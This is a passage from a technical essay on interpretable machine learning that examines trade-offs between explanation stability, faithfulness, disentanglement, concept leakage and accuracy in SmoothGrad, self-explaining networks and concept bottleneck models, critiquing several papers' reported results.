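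SmoothGrad explains f_σ, but the user receives predictions from f. Tan and Tian prove that SmoothGrad can become less faithful as it becomes more stable, and they argue that this trade-off exists for any model. They claim to be the first to introduce it, although *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* also derives a trade-off between the accuracy and the robustness of an explanation. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) call the distortion an "explanation gap" and measure it for several post-hoc methods.

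Smoothing can hide how a model behaves, as in this invented example of a lender. The lender's model gives a score of 0 to applicants who earn less than 29,900 a year and 1 to those who earn more than 30,100, and the score rises linearly in between. The table gives the slope that SmoothGrad would report per extra 1,000 of income. The last column gives the average squared error from using that slope to predict how the score changes when the income of an applicant who earns 31,000 is changed at random by about 2,000.

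| Smoothing σ | Slope at 29,000 | Slope at 30,000 | Slope at 31,000 | Error at 31,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 2,000 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.26 |

Without smoothing, the explanation changes abruptly at 30,000, as the model does. With σ = 2,000, the explanation is nearly the same for all three applicants and no longer shows the boundary, although the model still has it. Someone on 29,000 would conclude that an extra 500 adds 9 points to a score out of 100. In fact, an extra 500 adds nothing, and an extra 1,100 adds all 100 points.

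Yet the error in the last column first falls and then rises. The unsmoothed slope at 31,000 is correct for tiny changes in income but does not reflect the boundary 1,000 below. For normally distributed changes, the slope predicts best when it is smoothed by the same σ as the changes, so smoothing less than that also makes it less faithful. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) reports this pattern on MNIST. As the smoothing radius grew from 0.1 to 2.0, SmoothGrad became steadily more stable, while its error at predicting changes in the output first fell and then rose. Tan and Tian's trade-off therefore begins only after some amount of smoothing, which depends on how large a change the reader has in mind.

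### When the explanation also makes the prediction

A post-hoc method can smooth an explanation without changing any predictions, so the added stability reduces faithfulness but never accuracy. Self-explaining models don't have this option. If a SENN displays smoothed coefficients but predicts with the original ones, it is no longer self-explaining. If it predicts with the smoothed coefficients, the explanation still produces the prediction, but the prediction may change.

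Smoothing can change a prediction only slightly. In the earlier model whose risk score was the larger of two values, a defendant with 0.50 for prior offences and 0.49 for youth had coefficients of 1 and 0, which switched abruptly for a near-identical defendant. Smoothing makes both coefficients about 0.5 and moves the score from 0.50 to 0.495. The change can also be severe. If the lender has a special loan only for people who earn between 30,000 and 31,000, smoothing with σ = 2,000 keeps the score from ever rising above 0.20, and the model rejects everyone it should accept. How much accuracy smoothing removes depends on how many cases lie in such narrow regions.

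The theorem about free stability does not generally apply to SENNs. It concerns explanations that a method derives from the model, whereas a SENN's prediction fixes only the sum of the contributions. Two nearly identical defendants can therefore get the same risk score from very different coefficients. The theorem is relevant when the concepts are raw features and the stability penalty is close to zero, because the coefficients then match the model's gradient.

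A concept bottleneck model computes its prediction from its explanation, which is a set of concept scores. If a small change to a photograph moves each of 112 concept scores by at most 0.01, and no weight in the final layer exceeds 1 in absolute value, then the total for any species moves by at most 1.12. A species that leads by more than 2.24 therefore keeps its lead. Stable concept scores thus make the label somewhat robust, and requiring them may bring some of the accuracy loss that comes with robust predictions. Robust labels don't guarantee stable concept scores, since changes in several scores can cancel out.

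### What a robust model costs

The usual way to make predictions robust is adversarial training. An ordinary network minimises its average loss on the training images. Adversarial training minimises the average of

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y),

the loss on the worst version of each image that changes no pixel by more than ε. An algorithm finds a bad version by taking small steps that raise the loss, and pulls the image back whenever a step leaves the permitted range. The network then trains on the altered images.

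Bhusal and colleagues trained the same networks with and without this procedure, keeping the other settings identical. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing, and ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, adversarial training | Under attack, ordinary | Under attack, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 9.5% | 67.7% |
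| CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 4.8% | 54.3% |
| ImageNette | 96.3% | 70.8% | 1.6% | 12.2% |

Robustness lowered accuracy by at least ten points on every dataset, far more than stability did in any of the SENN experiments on MNIST. Some of this loss may be avoidable. On CIFAR-10, attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.1, about three times the usual 8/255. On ImageNette the limit was only 1/255, yet the model lost 25 points of accuracy and still failed on 88% of attacked images, so its training probably went badly. The experiment was designed to compare explanations, not to produce the best possible robust classifier.

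Weaker adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy less and can still provide most of the robustness. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, varied the strength of adversarial training for a small network on CIFAR-10, allowing input changes of up to 8/255. The mildest setting raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 23.6% and lowered ordinary accuracy from 79.1% to 75.6%. The strongest setting raised accuracy under attack to 34.9% but lowered ordinary accuracy to 60.3%.

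In 2018, Tsipras and colleagues argued that some of this loss may be unavoidable even with unlimited data. They considered data with one reliable feature and many weak ones. Suppose the reliable feature matches the label in 95% of cases, and each of 10,000 weak features has an average of 0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other, with noise of standard deviation 1. A single weak feature is nearly useless, but the average of all of them identifies the class 99.9% of the time. An attacker who shifts every weak feature by 0.06 can reverse that average, which reduces accuracy to about 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature is still 95% accurate under attack, but on ordinary data it is almost five points less accurate than one that uses the average. Any classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary data of this kind is at most 19% accurate under attack.

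The key question is whether photographs resemble this example. If images of different classes always differed by more than 2ε in at least one pixel, some classifier would be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, and the accuracy lost in practice would come from failing to find it. People can recognise photographs despite changes this small, which suggests that much better robust classifiers exist than the ones in the table.

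Adversarial training lowers accuracy, and its effect on the stability of explanations is mixed. Bhusal and colleagues measured saliency maps, which score each pixel by its influence on the prediction. After adversarial training, the maps changed less when the team added noise to the image. But the ratio of the change in the map to the change in the model's output rose from 2.33 to 2.55 on CIFAR-10 and from 11.03 to 13.12 on Fashion-MNIST. Part of that increase may be due to the robust model's output changing less. Blurring the network's internal features during adversarial training lowered the ratio on Fashion-MNIST to 11.77 and left accuracy about the same, but on ImageNette it reduced accuracy by another four points.

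*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* found that, on MNIST, every explanation method it tested was both more stable and more faithful on an adversarially trained network than on an ordinary one. *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* also found that explanations were more stable for adversarially trained models on small datasets, but not on larger ones.

### Changing the explanations and leaving the predictions robust

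If robust predictions and stable explanations were tightly linked, nobody could change one without the other. Chen, Huang and colleagues tried to do so with a method called SEP, which adds to adversarial training the term

λ‖I(x + ζ) − I(x)‖²,

where I(x) is the saliency map and ζ is random noise. A positive λ penalises maps that change under noise, and a negative λ rewards them. To test stability, the team took pairs of images and altered the first so that its map would resemble the map of the second. They used 150 images, which gives 22,350 ordered pairs, and counted a large remaining distance between the maps as a sign of stability. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10, with distances in units of 10⁻⁷. The last column, calculated from the two before it, gives the share of the distance that the attack removed.

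| Network and λ | Accuracy | Under attack | Distance before | Distance after | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet, zero | 64.9% | 35.1% | 16.9 | 6.9 | 59% |
| ConvNet, positive | 64.9% | 35.3% | 3.6 | 1.3 | 64% |
| ConvNet, negative | 64.6% | 34.9% | 19.0 | 7.6 | 60% |
| ResNet18, zero | 67.2% | 29.1% | 32.0 | 21.9 | 32% |
| ResNet18, positive | 66.7% | 29.7% | 12.0 | 8.0 | 33% |
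| ResNet18, negative | 39.2% | 29.3% | 70.2 | 36.3 | 48% |

The remaining distance varies about sixfold for ConvNet while accuracy under attack stays near 35%, and Chen, Huang and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of robustness are not strongly correlated. They also observe that most of the variation existed before the attack. A positive λ spreads each map over more of the image, so different images have similar maps, while a negative λ concentrates each map on a few pixels. The distance therefore reflects both how distinctive the maps are and how well they resist attack.

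The three ConvNets are about equally stable when measured by the share of the original distance that the attack removed, which weakens the case for a separation between robust explanations and robust predictions. The ResNet18 results still support a separation, but in the opposite direction. The attack removed 48% of the original distance for the network with a negative λ, compared with about a third for the other two, although that network still had the largest remaining distance. Some Fashion-MNIST results are also suspect because accuracy was higher under attack than without it (74.0% against 62.9% in one case), which should not happen if the attack works.

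How much a positive λ reduced ordinary accuracy depended on the type of map. The maps in the table multiply the gradient by the pixel values, and penalising changes in them barely lowered accuracy beyond the loss from adversarial training. When the team penalised the plain gradient instead, ConvNet's accuracy fell by another 12 points, to 52.9%, while ResNet18's fell by only half a point.

### Keeping the top features in place

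Chen, Guo and colleagues, in *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, seek stable explanations without adversarial training. They argue that people look mostly at the highest-ranked features, so the ranking matters more than the exact scores. Their method, R2ET, minimises

classification loss − λ₁ Σ (Iᵢ − Iⱼ) + λ₂‖H‖,

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, the sum pairs each of the top k features with each of the others, and H measures how fast the importances change with the input. The λ₁ term widens the gap between the top features and the rest, and the λ₂ term slows the changes.

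If the difference between two importance scores can change by at most 2 per unit of change in the input, a difference of 0.01 guarantees their order only for input changes up to 0.005, while a difference of 0.4 guarantees it for changes up to 0.2.

The next table shows the percentage of the top k features that stayed in the top k after an attack on the ranking, where k is 8 for the first three datasets and 50 for the rest. ROCT contains eye scans, and ADHD and BP contain graphs of brain data. In this test, adversarial training used images altered to disturb the ranking.

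| Dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | λ₂ term only | R2ET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 87.6 | 68.4 | 87.1 | 92.1 |
| Bank | 83.0 | 80.0 | 78.4 | 80.4 |
| COMPAS | 84.2 | 84.2 | 82.6 | 92.0 |
| MNIST | 59.0 | 56.0 | 85.2 | 85.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 66.5 | 61.6 | 77.1 | 75.0 |
| ROCT | 71.9 | 78.0 | 78.9 | 79.3 |
| ADHD | 45.5 | 59.4 | 58.2 | 71.6 |
| BP | 69.4 | 72.0 | 75.0 | 71.5 |

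R2ET beat ordinary training on seven of the eight datasets. On Bank, a version without the λ₂ term kept all the top features in place. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, nearly all of R2ET's gain came from the λ₂ term alone. Adversarial training did worse than ordinary training on four datasets, which is further evidence against a tight link between robust explanations and robust predictions, although the team used a fast form of it that takes little compute.

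The claim that R2ET retains accuracy needs qualification because Chen, Guo and colleagues generally reported a model only if its AUC was close to that of the ordinary network. For example, the minimum was 0.86 on CIFAR-10, where the ordinary network had 0.87, and 0.74 on ADHD, where it had 0.76. The results show that some settings improve stability while lowering AUC by at most 0.02, but they don't show how much a stronger penalty would reduce accuracy.

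Most of these explanations are post-hoc saliency maps. The exception, ROCT, stabilised which of 512 internal features responded most strongly to a scan. Those features resemble the concepts of a self-explaining model but have no names. The gain was 7.4 points, with an AUC of at least 0.82, the same as the ordinary network's.

### Stability as a sign of faithfulness

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that robustness should help researchers find faithful explanations, which seems to contradict Tan and Tian. Their example is a system that translates "the doctor" into Spanish as the masculine "el doctor". If every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, a neuron that triggers the masculine form might detect either doctors or men, and both explanations would fit the data perfectly. Only one is likely to hold for sentences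 about women doctors or male nurses.

For Lee and colleagues, robustness means that a claim about the model stays true when the data change, so the model's behavior can prove the claim wrong. Tan and Tian's theorems instead concern whether the explanation itself stays the same when the input changes. The lender's slope with σ = 10,000 is almost perfectly stable, but the claim that an extra 1,000 of income adds 4 points is false for nearly every applicant. Stability that comes from smoothing is therefore no evidence of faithfulness. Lee and colleagues offer no experiment of their own, and they accept that reproducibility is necessary but not sufficient.

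The argument has better support when the model itself is smooth. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, treat an explanation as faithful if it points straight at the nearest decision boundary, where the label changes. They prove that if the gradient changes by at most λ per unit of distance, the gradient's error by this standard is at most λ times the distance to the boundary. On CIFAR-10, the average difference between the gradient at the image and the gradient at the boundary was 59.9 for an ordinary network and 1.23 for an adversarially trained one. Some of that drop may occur only because robust networks have smaller gradients.

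Wang and colleagues also prove that, for one-layer networks, smoothing brings the gradient closer to this standard. Their result conflicts with Tan and Tian's because the two use different standards. For the applicant earning 31,000, smoothing shows that a boundary is near but misstates the effect of a small raise.

*Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (2022) sensibly proposes requiring stable explanations only from robust models. Two applicants earning 29,900 and 30,100 get opposite decisions from the lender, so they ought to get different explanations. For a SENN, this means a heavy stability penalty is appropriate only where the right answer changes gradually, because where it changes abruptly, the penalty forces the model to blur a real boundary and lowers its accuracy.

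## Disentanglement: what separating the concepts costs

Suppose a SENN has two concepts for handwritten digits, and the digits vary in stroke width w and slant s, independently of each other. The concepts are disentangled if one score follows only the width and the other only the slant. An entangled model might instead compute

h₁ = (w + s)/√2 and h₂ = (w − s)/√2.

If width w and slant s are in standard units, with 0 as the average, a digit with w = 1 and s = 1 gets scores of 1.41 and 0. The second score is 0 whenever w and s are equal, so a reader can't tell from it whether the digit slants at all. But the two scores together contain the same information as w and s, and even a linear label predictor would do equally well with either pair. Separating these concepts therefore doesn't itself reduce accuracy. Any loss comes from the method used to separate them, which may discard information.

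### How a β-VAE learns concepts

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tried to keep concepts distinct by letting only a few of them be active for each image. As the Amsterdam students point out in *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, this does not stop a single concept from mixing thickness and roundness. They and a second student team both turned to the β-VAE, a network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them. Its encoder turns an image x into a normal distribution q(z|x) over concept scores z, and its decoder rebuilds the image from scores drawn from that distribution. Training maximises

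average of log p(x|z) − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term is high when the decoder reconstructs the image well. The second uses the KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Here p(z) is a standard normal distribution, whose components are independent. If a concept has mean μ and standard deviation σ for some image, it adds

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

to the divergence. Raising β pulls the scores harder towards the standard normal distribution, and the hope is that they become independent of one another as a result.

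The same term also limits how much information the scores carry about the image. A concept that encodes an unusual slant precisely, with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1, adds 3.8 to the penalty. A concept adds nothing if it has μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image, but its score then carries no information about the image. Training therefore keeps information only if it improves the reconstruction enough to outweigh the penalty.

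Separating the concepts can remove information the classifier needs, because the reconstruction term measures error over all the pixels and the label may depend on very few of them. In a simplified linear β-VAE whose decoder noise has variance 1, the model keeps a factor only if leaving it out would add more than β to the average squared pixel error. Suppose leaving out slant would add 30, leaving out width would add 20, and leaving out the gap at the top that separates a 4 from a 9 would add 3. The model keeps all three factors with β = 1, but with β = 4 it drops the gap, and many 4s and 9s become indistinguishable from their concept scores, although the reconstructions still look good.

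A SENN has some protection against this because the classification loss also trains the concepts and can push them to keep the gap. It also computes its coefficients from the whole image, so they can supply information the concepts have lost. Accuracy may therefore stay high even if the concepts have become nearly useless to the classifier.

### Two student extensions of the SENN

The Amsterdam students' model, DiSENN, replaces the SENN's autoencoder with a β-VAE and leaves the rest almost unchanged. To display a concept, DiSENN varies that concept's score, holds the others fixed and shows the images the decoder produces, whereas the SENN shows the training images that score highest on the concept. In one example, the first concept changes a digit's width and the second its angle, as the students intended.

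Their explanation of a 7 was less successful. As one concept's score changed, a round blob opened at its left corner, became a 7 and then turned into a diagonal stroke. The concept counted towards a 7 and against a 5, which makes sense, but another concept overlapped with it. The students conclude that the concepts are "still not disentangled enough". The post gives no accuracy figures for DiSENN, so it doesn't show how much disentangling the concepts reduces accuracy.

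Günther, Höhn and Schnuck's model, VaeSENN, separates style from content in two stages, each with a β-VAE. The first gives its decoder the digit's label, so its scores need to encode only what the label doesn't determine, such as rotation. The second learns the concepts, and its decoder receives the style scores from the first, so the concepts need to encode only what those scores don't capture. In *Self-Explaining Neural Networks Revisited*, VaeSENN is about as accurate as a SENN on MNIST and CIFAR10. The space of concept scores became smoother, and adding noise to the scores still gave recognisable digits, but the concepts were not clearly more diverse.

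These results are weak evidence that disentanglement doesn't reduce accuracy. The VaeSENN comparison covers stability penalties from 0.0001 to 1, but a different parameter, β, controls the pressure to disentangle. The comparison also lacks an unconstrained baseline, and neither team measured disentanglement with a numerical score. If VaeSENN's concepts are no more distinct than a SENN's, the models' similar accuracy doesn't show how making concepts more distinct affects accuracy.

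VaeSENN's design also has a drawback for explanation because it treats a digit's width and slant as style, leaving little for the concepts to encode except which digit it is. The team's plots show the concept scores clustering by class. Such concepts make classification easy but explain little about it, and they exclude the factors a person could most easily name.

### Why images alone do not determine the concepts

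Poor training may explain part of the overlap in DiSENN, but there is also a more basic obstacle. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that unsupervised disentanglement, where training uses images without labels for the factors behind them, is impossible without built-in assumptions about both the model and the data.

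The digit example contains the main idea of the proof. Let w and s be independent and normally distributed. Then h₁ and h₂ are also independent and normally distributed, with the same means and variances. Suppose two programs draw digits. The first picks w and s at random and draws a digit with that width and slant. The second picks h₁ and h₂ at random, computes w = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and s = (h₁ − h₂)/√2, and draws the digit from those values. Both programs produce the same images equally often, so no number of images can reveal which program made them. But a model that recovers w and s is disentangled for the first program and entangled for the second, because changing either h₁ or h₂ changes both of the model's scores.

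The theorem applies to any two or more independent factors with a joint density, whether or not they are normal. *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021) explains that a second set of factors always exists that produces the same images, and that changing one original factor changes every factor in this second set. The β-VAE's penalty cannot favour the right set just by rewarding independent, normally distributed scores, because both sets have that property.

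Disentanglement may still be possible in practice despite this result because, as *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out, real data may have structure that a suitable model can exploit. But someone has to choose that model, and Locatello and colleagues could not identify the well-disentangled models in their experiments without supervision. A researcher who tunes β on images alone therefore cannot reliably tell whether a model that lost accuracy has become more disentangled.

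In the same experiments, Locatello and colleagues found no sign that greater disentanglement reduced the number of examples needed for later tasks. Such a reduction, which might occur if separate concepts made the classifier's task simpler, would lower its estimation error and offset some of the lost accuracy.

### What concept labels fix, and what they leave open

Labels for width and slant remove the ambiguity between the two drawing programs. The entangled score h₁ has a correlation of only 0.71 with the width, so a training loss that compares it with the true width will penalise it. Concept bottleneck models have such labels, so they are much better placed to separate the two concepts than DiSENN or VaeSENN.

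But the concept labels require only that each score predict its own concept, and the score may also contain other information. Suppose "thick stroke" has a yes-or-no label, and the model computes a score of 5 + 0.1s for thick digits and −5 + 0.1s for thin ones, where s is the digit's slant. Classifying digits by the sign of the score gives 100% concept accuracy, but a label predictor can still recover the slant from the score's difference from 5 or −5.

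Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) make this their main objection to the standard design in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*. They note that, in the worst case, a single score could encode the entire image and still satisfy the concept loss. Separate layers for each concept don't prevent this either, although they need not reduce accuracy. Saralajew and colleagues found that concept accuracy on CUB was higher with separate output layers than with a shared one.

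Most real concepts are correlated, so their scores shouldn't be fully independent. Birds with one kind of beak tend to have certain wings, for example, so accurate scores for beak and wing type will be correlated. The oracle impurity score allows for this by counting as impurity only the difference between how well each concept's score predicts the other concepts and how well the true concept predicts them.

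### Restricting each score to its own concept

Almudévar and colleagues propose the Minimal Concept Bottleneck Model (MCBM), which adds a penalty for anything in a score that its concept does not account for. Writing zⱼ for the score of concept j and cⱼ for its true value, the model minimises

label loss + λ · concept loss + γ Σⱼ KL(p(zⱼ|x) ‖ q(zⱼ|cⱼ)).

The last term compares the distribution of the score given the image with a prediction of it from the concept label alone. If the two match, the image has contributed nothing beyond the concept. This is an information bottleneck, a limit on how much information may pass through part of a model. In the yes-or-no case, the MCBM adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each score, and the penalty for an image becomes

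(γ/2) Σⱼ (fⱼ(x) − tⱼ)²,

where fⱼ(x) is the score before noise and tⱼ is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. All thick digits are thus pulled towards a score of 3, whatever their slant. The noise also hides small differences: a slant encoded as 3.1 instead of 3.0 would be almost undetectable.

To test the method, Almudévar and colleagues left some relevant factors out of the concept list. They then measured leaked information as the share of the uncertainty about an omitted factor that the scores removed, beyond what the true concepts removed. Each cell in the table gives task accuracy, with leaked information in brackets, both in percent. MPI3D and Shapes3D contain images of simple objects, and AwA2 contains photographs of animals.

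| Dataset | Ordinary network | Standard concept model | MCBM, low γ | MCBM, medium γ | MCBM, high γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 100.0 (35.0) | 99.9 (28.1) | 92.7 (10.7) | 46.0 (6.7) | 24.9 (0.0) |
| Shapes3D | 100.0 (45.5) | 100.0 (18.1) | 100.0 (2.5) | 32.2 (0.2) | 30.1 (0.0) |
| CIFAR-10 | 72.1 (19.8) | 73.8 (18.5) | 72.4 (18.0) | 70.8 (18.1) | 70.5 (17.6) |
| CUB | 77.4 (3.8) | 77.6 (3.8) | 78.3 (3.4) | 77.4 (2.8) | 73.5 (2.4) |
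| AwA2 | 91.6 (1.5) | 91.1 (1.4) | 90.6 (1.0) | 90.1 (0.9) | 88.7 (0.7) |

These results come from a sweep over γ, which a fair comparison needs. On CUB, accuracy is 0.9 points above the baseline at low γ, equal to it at medium γ and 3.9 points below it at high γ.

The large drop in accuracy on MPI3D and Shapes3D is mostly due to the choice of concepts. Two other models that pass only yes-or-no concepts to the label predictor reached about 24% on MPI3D and 30% on Shapes3D, almost the same as the MCBM at high γ. The concepts evidently can't support higher accuracy, and the ordinary concept model reached 100% by using information they do not contain. Almudévar and colleagues therefore argue that the fall in accuracy "should not be viewed negatively". That is reasonable if the purpose is to learn how much the named concepts can predict, but a user who needs the right label still loses 75 points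 of accuracy.

The Shapes3D results also show a weakness in the leakage measure. At low γ, measured leakage falls to 2.5%, yet accuracy stays at 100%, far above what the concepts support. The measure covers only the omitted factors, here the floor and wall colours, so information about the label itself can still pass through the scores without being counted.

The penalty reduced leakage less on photographs. At high γ on CIFAR-10, the MCBM leaked 17.6%, compared with 18.5% for the standard concept model, and was 3.3 points less accurate. On CUB, leakage fell from 3.8% to 2.4%, but its standard deviation was about one percentage point. Other measures of how closely the scores match the concepts improved on all five datasets as γ rose. Concept accuracy on CUB fell only from 96.3% to 95.8%.

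### An independent test

In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) trained the MCBM and five other concept models with the same ResNet-50 backbone as an ordinary network. With γ = 0.3, the MCBM reached 74% task accuracy on CUB, one point more than the ordinary network. But its concept accuracy was only 72%, while the other concept models all reached 95% or 96%. With concept accuracy that low, the MCBM's result does not show that a model can separate concepts without losing accuracy.

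This is very different from the 96% that Almudévar and colleagues report, and Alshami and colleagues do not explain the gap. Unstable training is one possible explanation. When Alshami and colleagues tested models on images edited to replace one attribute with another, the MCBM's success at detecting the new attribute had a standard deviation of 18 points across three runs, compared with less than 2 for every other model. On Pascal-Part, a dataset of object parts, the MCBM's concept accuracy was also low, at 77%, and its task accuracy was 83%, compared with 89% for the ordinary network.

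The CUB baseline is matched but weak. Its 73% accuracy is nearly 14 points below the 86.7% that Norrenbrock and colleagues obtained from a ResNet-50, which suggests that better training or larger images would help considerably. Whether the concept models would improve as much is unknown.

Alshami and colleagues also measured purity, which is high when each true concept matches one score much better than it matches any other. The purest models were those that pass only yes-or-no concepts to the label predictor. On CUB, their label accuracy was 72% or 73%, about the same as the ordinary network's. On Pascal-Part, it was between 52% and 70%, far below the ordinary network's 89%. Two versions of the same model had the lowest and highest accuracy in that range, yet both predicted 96% of concepts correctly. At least part of the loss therefore seems to come from difficulty in training these models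 rather than from the purity of their concepts.

### Penalising all information about the image

Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, report that a different penalty improves accuracy and reduces leakage at the same time. They maximise

I(Z; C) + I(C; Y) − β I(X; C),

where X is the image, Z the network's internal representation, C the concept scores and Y the label. I(A; B) is the mutual information between A and B, the amount that knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. One version of the method adds an estimate of β I(X; C) to the usual concept and label losses, and the other uses a bound that is easier to compute. This β has no connection with the β-VAE's, although it also limits information.

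The penalty on I(X; C) is less specific than the MCBM's. I(X; C) includes the information the scores are supposed to carry, so even a perfect score for "thick stroke" increases it. The penalty also limits only the total information, so the score for width can still contain information about slant.

Galliamov and colleagues tested both versions on three datasets and, by their count, six model families. On CUB, every model's accuracy rose, by 0.4 to 4.7 points. On AwA2, accuracy fell in seven of fourteen comparisons, rose in six and stayed the same in one, which does not support the paper's claim of consistent improvement. On aPY, a collection of everyday objects, accuracy rose in eight of ten comparisons, and the two simplest models gained between 5 and 6 points.

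The impurity results are better. For a standard concept model trained jointly on concepts and labels, the oracle impurity score on CUB fell from 4.7 to 2.0, and it fell for every other model too. But larger drops in impurity didn't bring larger gains in accuracy. The model whose accuracy rose most, by up to 4.7 points, had only a small drop in impurity, from 3.8 to 3.6 or 3.7. Another model's impurity fell from 4.3 to 2.6, but its accuracy rose by only half a point. Purer concepts are therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the higher accuracy.

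The baselines explain some of it. Galliamov and colleagues took the accuracies of the unpenalised models from earlier papers, although they report that their reruns came within one standard deviation of those figures. More importantly, they trained the standard models for 100 passes through the data, while the original study used 1,000. The next table gives their CUB results for different lengths of training. It includes ProbCBM, a concept model that predicts a distribution for each concept.

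| Model | Passes through the data | No penalty | With penalty (two versions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, joint training | 100 | 70.8% | 72.6%, 72.7% |
| Standard, joint training | 1,000 | 79.5% | 80.6%, 81.0% |
| ProbCBM | 50 | 70.2% | 70.8%, 71.0% |
| ProbCBM | 100 | 71.8% | 73.2%, 73.4% |

Longer training raised the standard model's accuracy by 8.7 points, more than four times as much as the penalty did. It also made this simple model more accurate than any penalised model in the paper's main comparison, the best of which reached 77.8%. With 1,000 passes, the penalty's advantage shrank to between 1.1 and 1.5 points. No such check exists for aPY, where the standard models gained most.

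Even the smaller advantage may not come from the penalty. Changing β from 0.10 to 0.90 moved accuracy on CUB by at most half a point, which is surprising if β controls the effect. The penalised models also have extra layers that add random noise to the concept scores. Training with noise is a common way to reduce overfitting and might raise accuracy by itself. ProbCBM, which also treats its concepts as uncertain, scored 86.3% on aPY without the penalty, compared with 79.7% for the standard model. Adding the penalty raised ProbCBM's accuracy by at most one point.

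Some of the smallest gains are also uncertain. One model that used yes-or-no concepts rose from 65.0% to 65.5% on CUB in the main results but scored 64.7% in a second set in the appendix. The 65.5% and 64.7% scores are both averages with a reported standard deviation of 0.000, so the real variation must be larger than reported.

Galliamov and colleagues also prove that a small enough β lowers an upper limit on the model's expected loss on new data, though not necessarily the loss itself. Their measurements raise a further doubt about the mechanism, because in the standard jointly trained model, I(X; C) was higher with the penalty than without it. They suggest that the unpenalised model compresses too much and loses useful features. If so, the penalised model was more accurate because its concepts carried more information about the image, and the improvement is little evidence of how accuracy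 changes when concepts carry less.

A better test would train the same network, with the extra layers and the noise, at β = 0. Any remaining gain would then come from the penalty. That gain would still have to be weighed against the accuracy of a model trained only to predict the species. Galliamov and colleagues report 91.9% for such a model on CUB, almost 11 points above their best penalised model.

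## Concept completeness: the accuracy gap and the side channels that close it

A model can be inaccurate even when its concepts are perfectly separated, because together they may not contain enough information to identify the label. Completeness is the degree to which the concepts contain this information, and it limits the accuracy of any model that predicts from them alone.

### The ceiling on a strict bottleneck

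In this invented example, a model must sort 400 photographs into four species using three yes-or-no concepts. Two of the species are crows, and they have the same values for all three concepts.

| Species | Photographs | Black wing | Cone-shaped beak | Red breast | Best possible prediction | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American crow | 120 | yes | no | no | American crow | 120 |
| Fish crow | 80 | yes | no | no | American crow | 0 |
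| Northern cardinal | 100 | no | yes | yes | Northern cardinal | 100 |
| American goldfinch | 100 | yes | yes | no | American goldfinch | 100 |

Calling every crow an American crow gives 320 correct answers out of 400, or 80%. In general, if c is a full list of concept values and y a label, the ceiling is

Σ_c P(c) · max over y of P(y | c).

If a black box reaches 95% on these photographs, the bottleneck lowers accuracy by at least 15 points. A fourth concept that separates the crows would raise the bottleneck's maximum accuracy to 100%.

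The ceiling holds only if the scores contain nothing beyond the concepts' true values. A model can also fall short of it because it predicts some concepts wrongly or because its label predictor is too simple to combine them properly. An accuracy gap alone does not show which is responsible.

### Three ways to train a bottleneck

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the concept predictor g and the label predictor f:

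- In independent training, f learns from the true concept values. At test time it receives g's predictions instead, including mistakes of a kind it never saw in training.
- In sequential training, g learns first and f then learns from g's predictions, so f can give less weight to concepts that g often gets wrong.
- In joint training, both learn at once, so the label error can also change the concept scores. The larger the weight λ on the concept error, the closer this comes to sequential training.

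The table gives their results on CUB bird images and on knee X-rays, where the model predicts an arthritis grade from 0 to 3. The last network learns to predict the concepts as a side task, but it can predict the label without using them.

| Model | Accuracy on birds | Typical error in knee grade |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 76.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 75.7% | 0.418 |
| Joint bottleneck | 80.1% | 0.418 |
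| Ordinary network | 82.5% | 0.441 |
| Ordinary network with concepts as a side task | 83.8% | 0.425 |

In the bird results, the joint bottleneck makes 14% more mistakes than the ordinary network, and the sequential one makes 39% more. Koh and colleagues conclude that they see no overall trade-off between task accuracy and concept accuracy, which describes these results too favorably.

The comparison also favours the bottlenecks because they learn from concept annotations that the ordinary network never receives. The network in the last row has the same annotations, so it is the better baseline. Against that baseline, the joint model's accuracy gap on birds grows from 2.4 to 3.7 points, and its advantage on knees shrinks from 0.023 to 0.007, which is within the variation between runs. Most of the improvement on knees therefore seems to come from the extra annotations, not the bottleneck.

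Still, the bottleneck did no harm on knees, and there are good reasons for that. Its ten concepts are findings that radiologists use to assign the grade, so they should be nearly complete. With about a quarter of the training data, the sequential model performed as well as the ordinary network did with all of it. Koh and colleagues explain this with a simplified case in which the concepts are linear functions of d input features plus noise, and the label is a linear function of k concepts plus noise. With unlimited growth in the training data, the independent bottleneck's error above the best possible, divided by the ordinary model's, is at most

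((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²),

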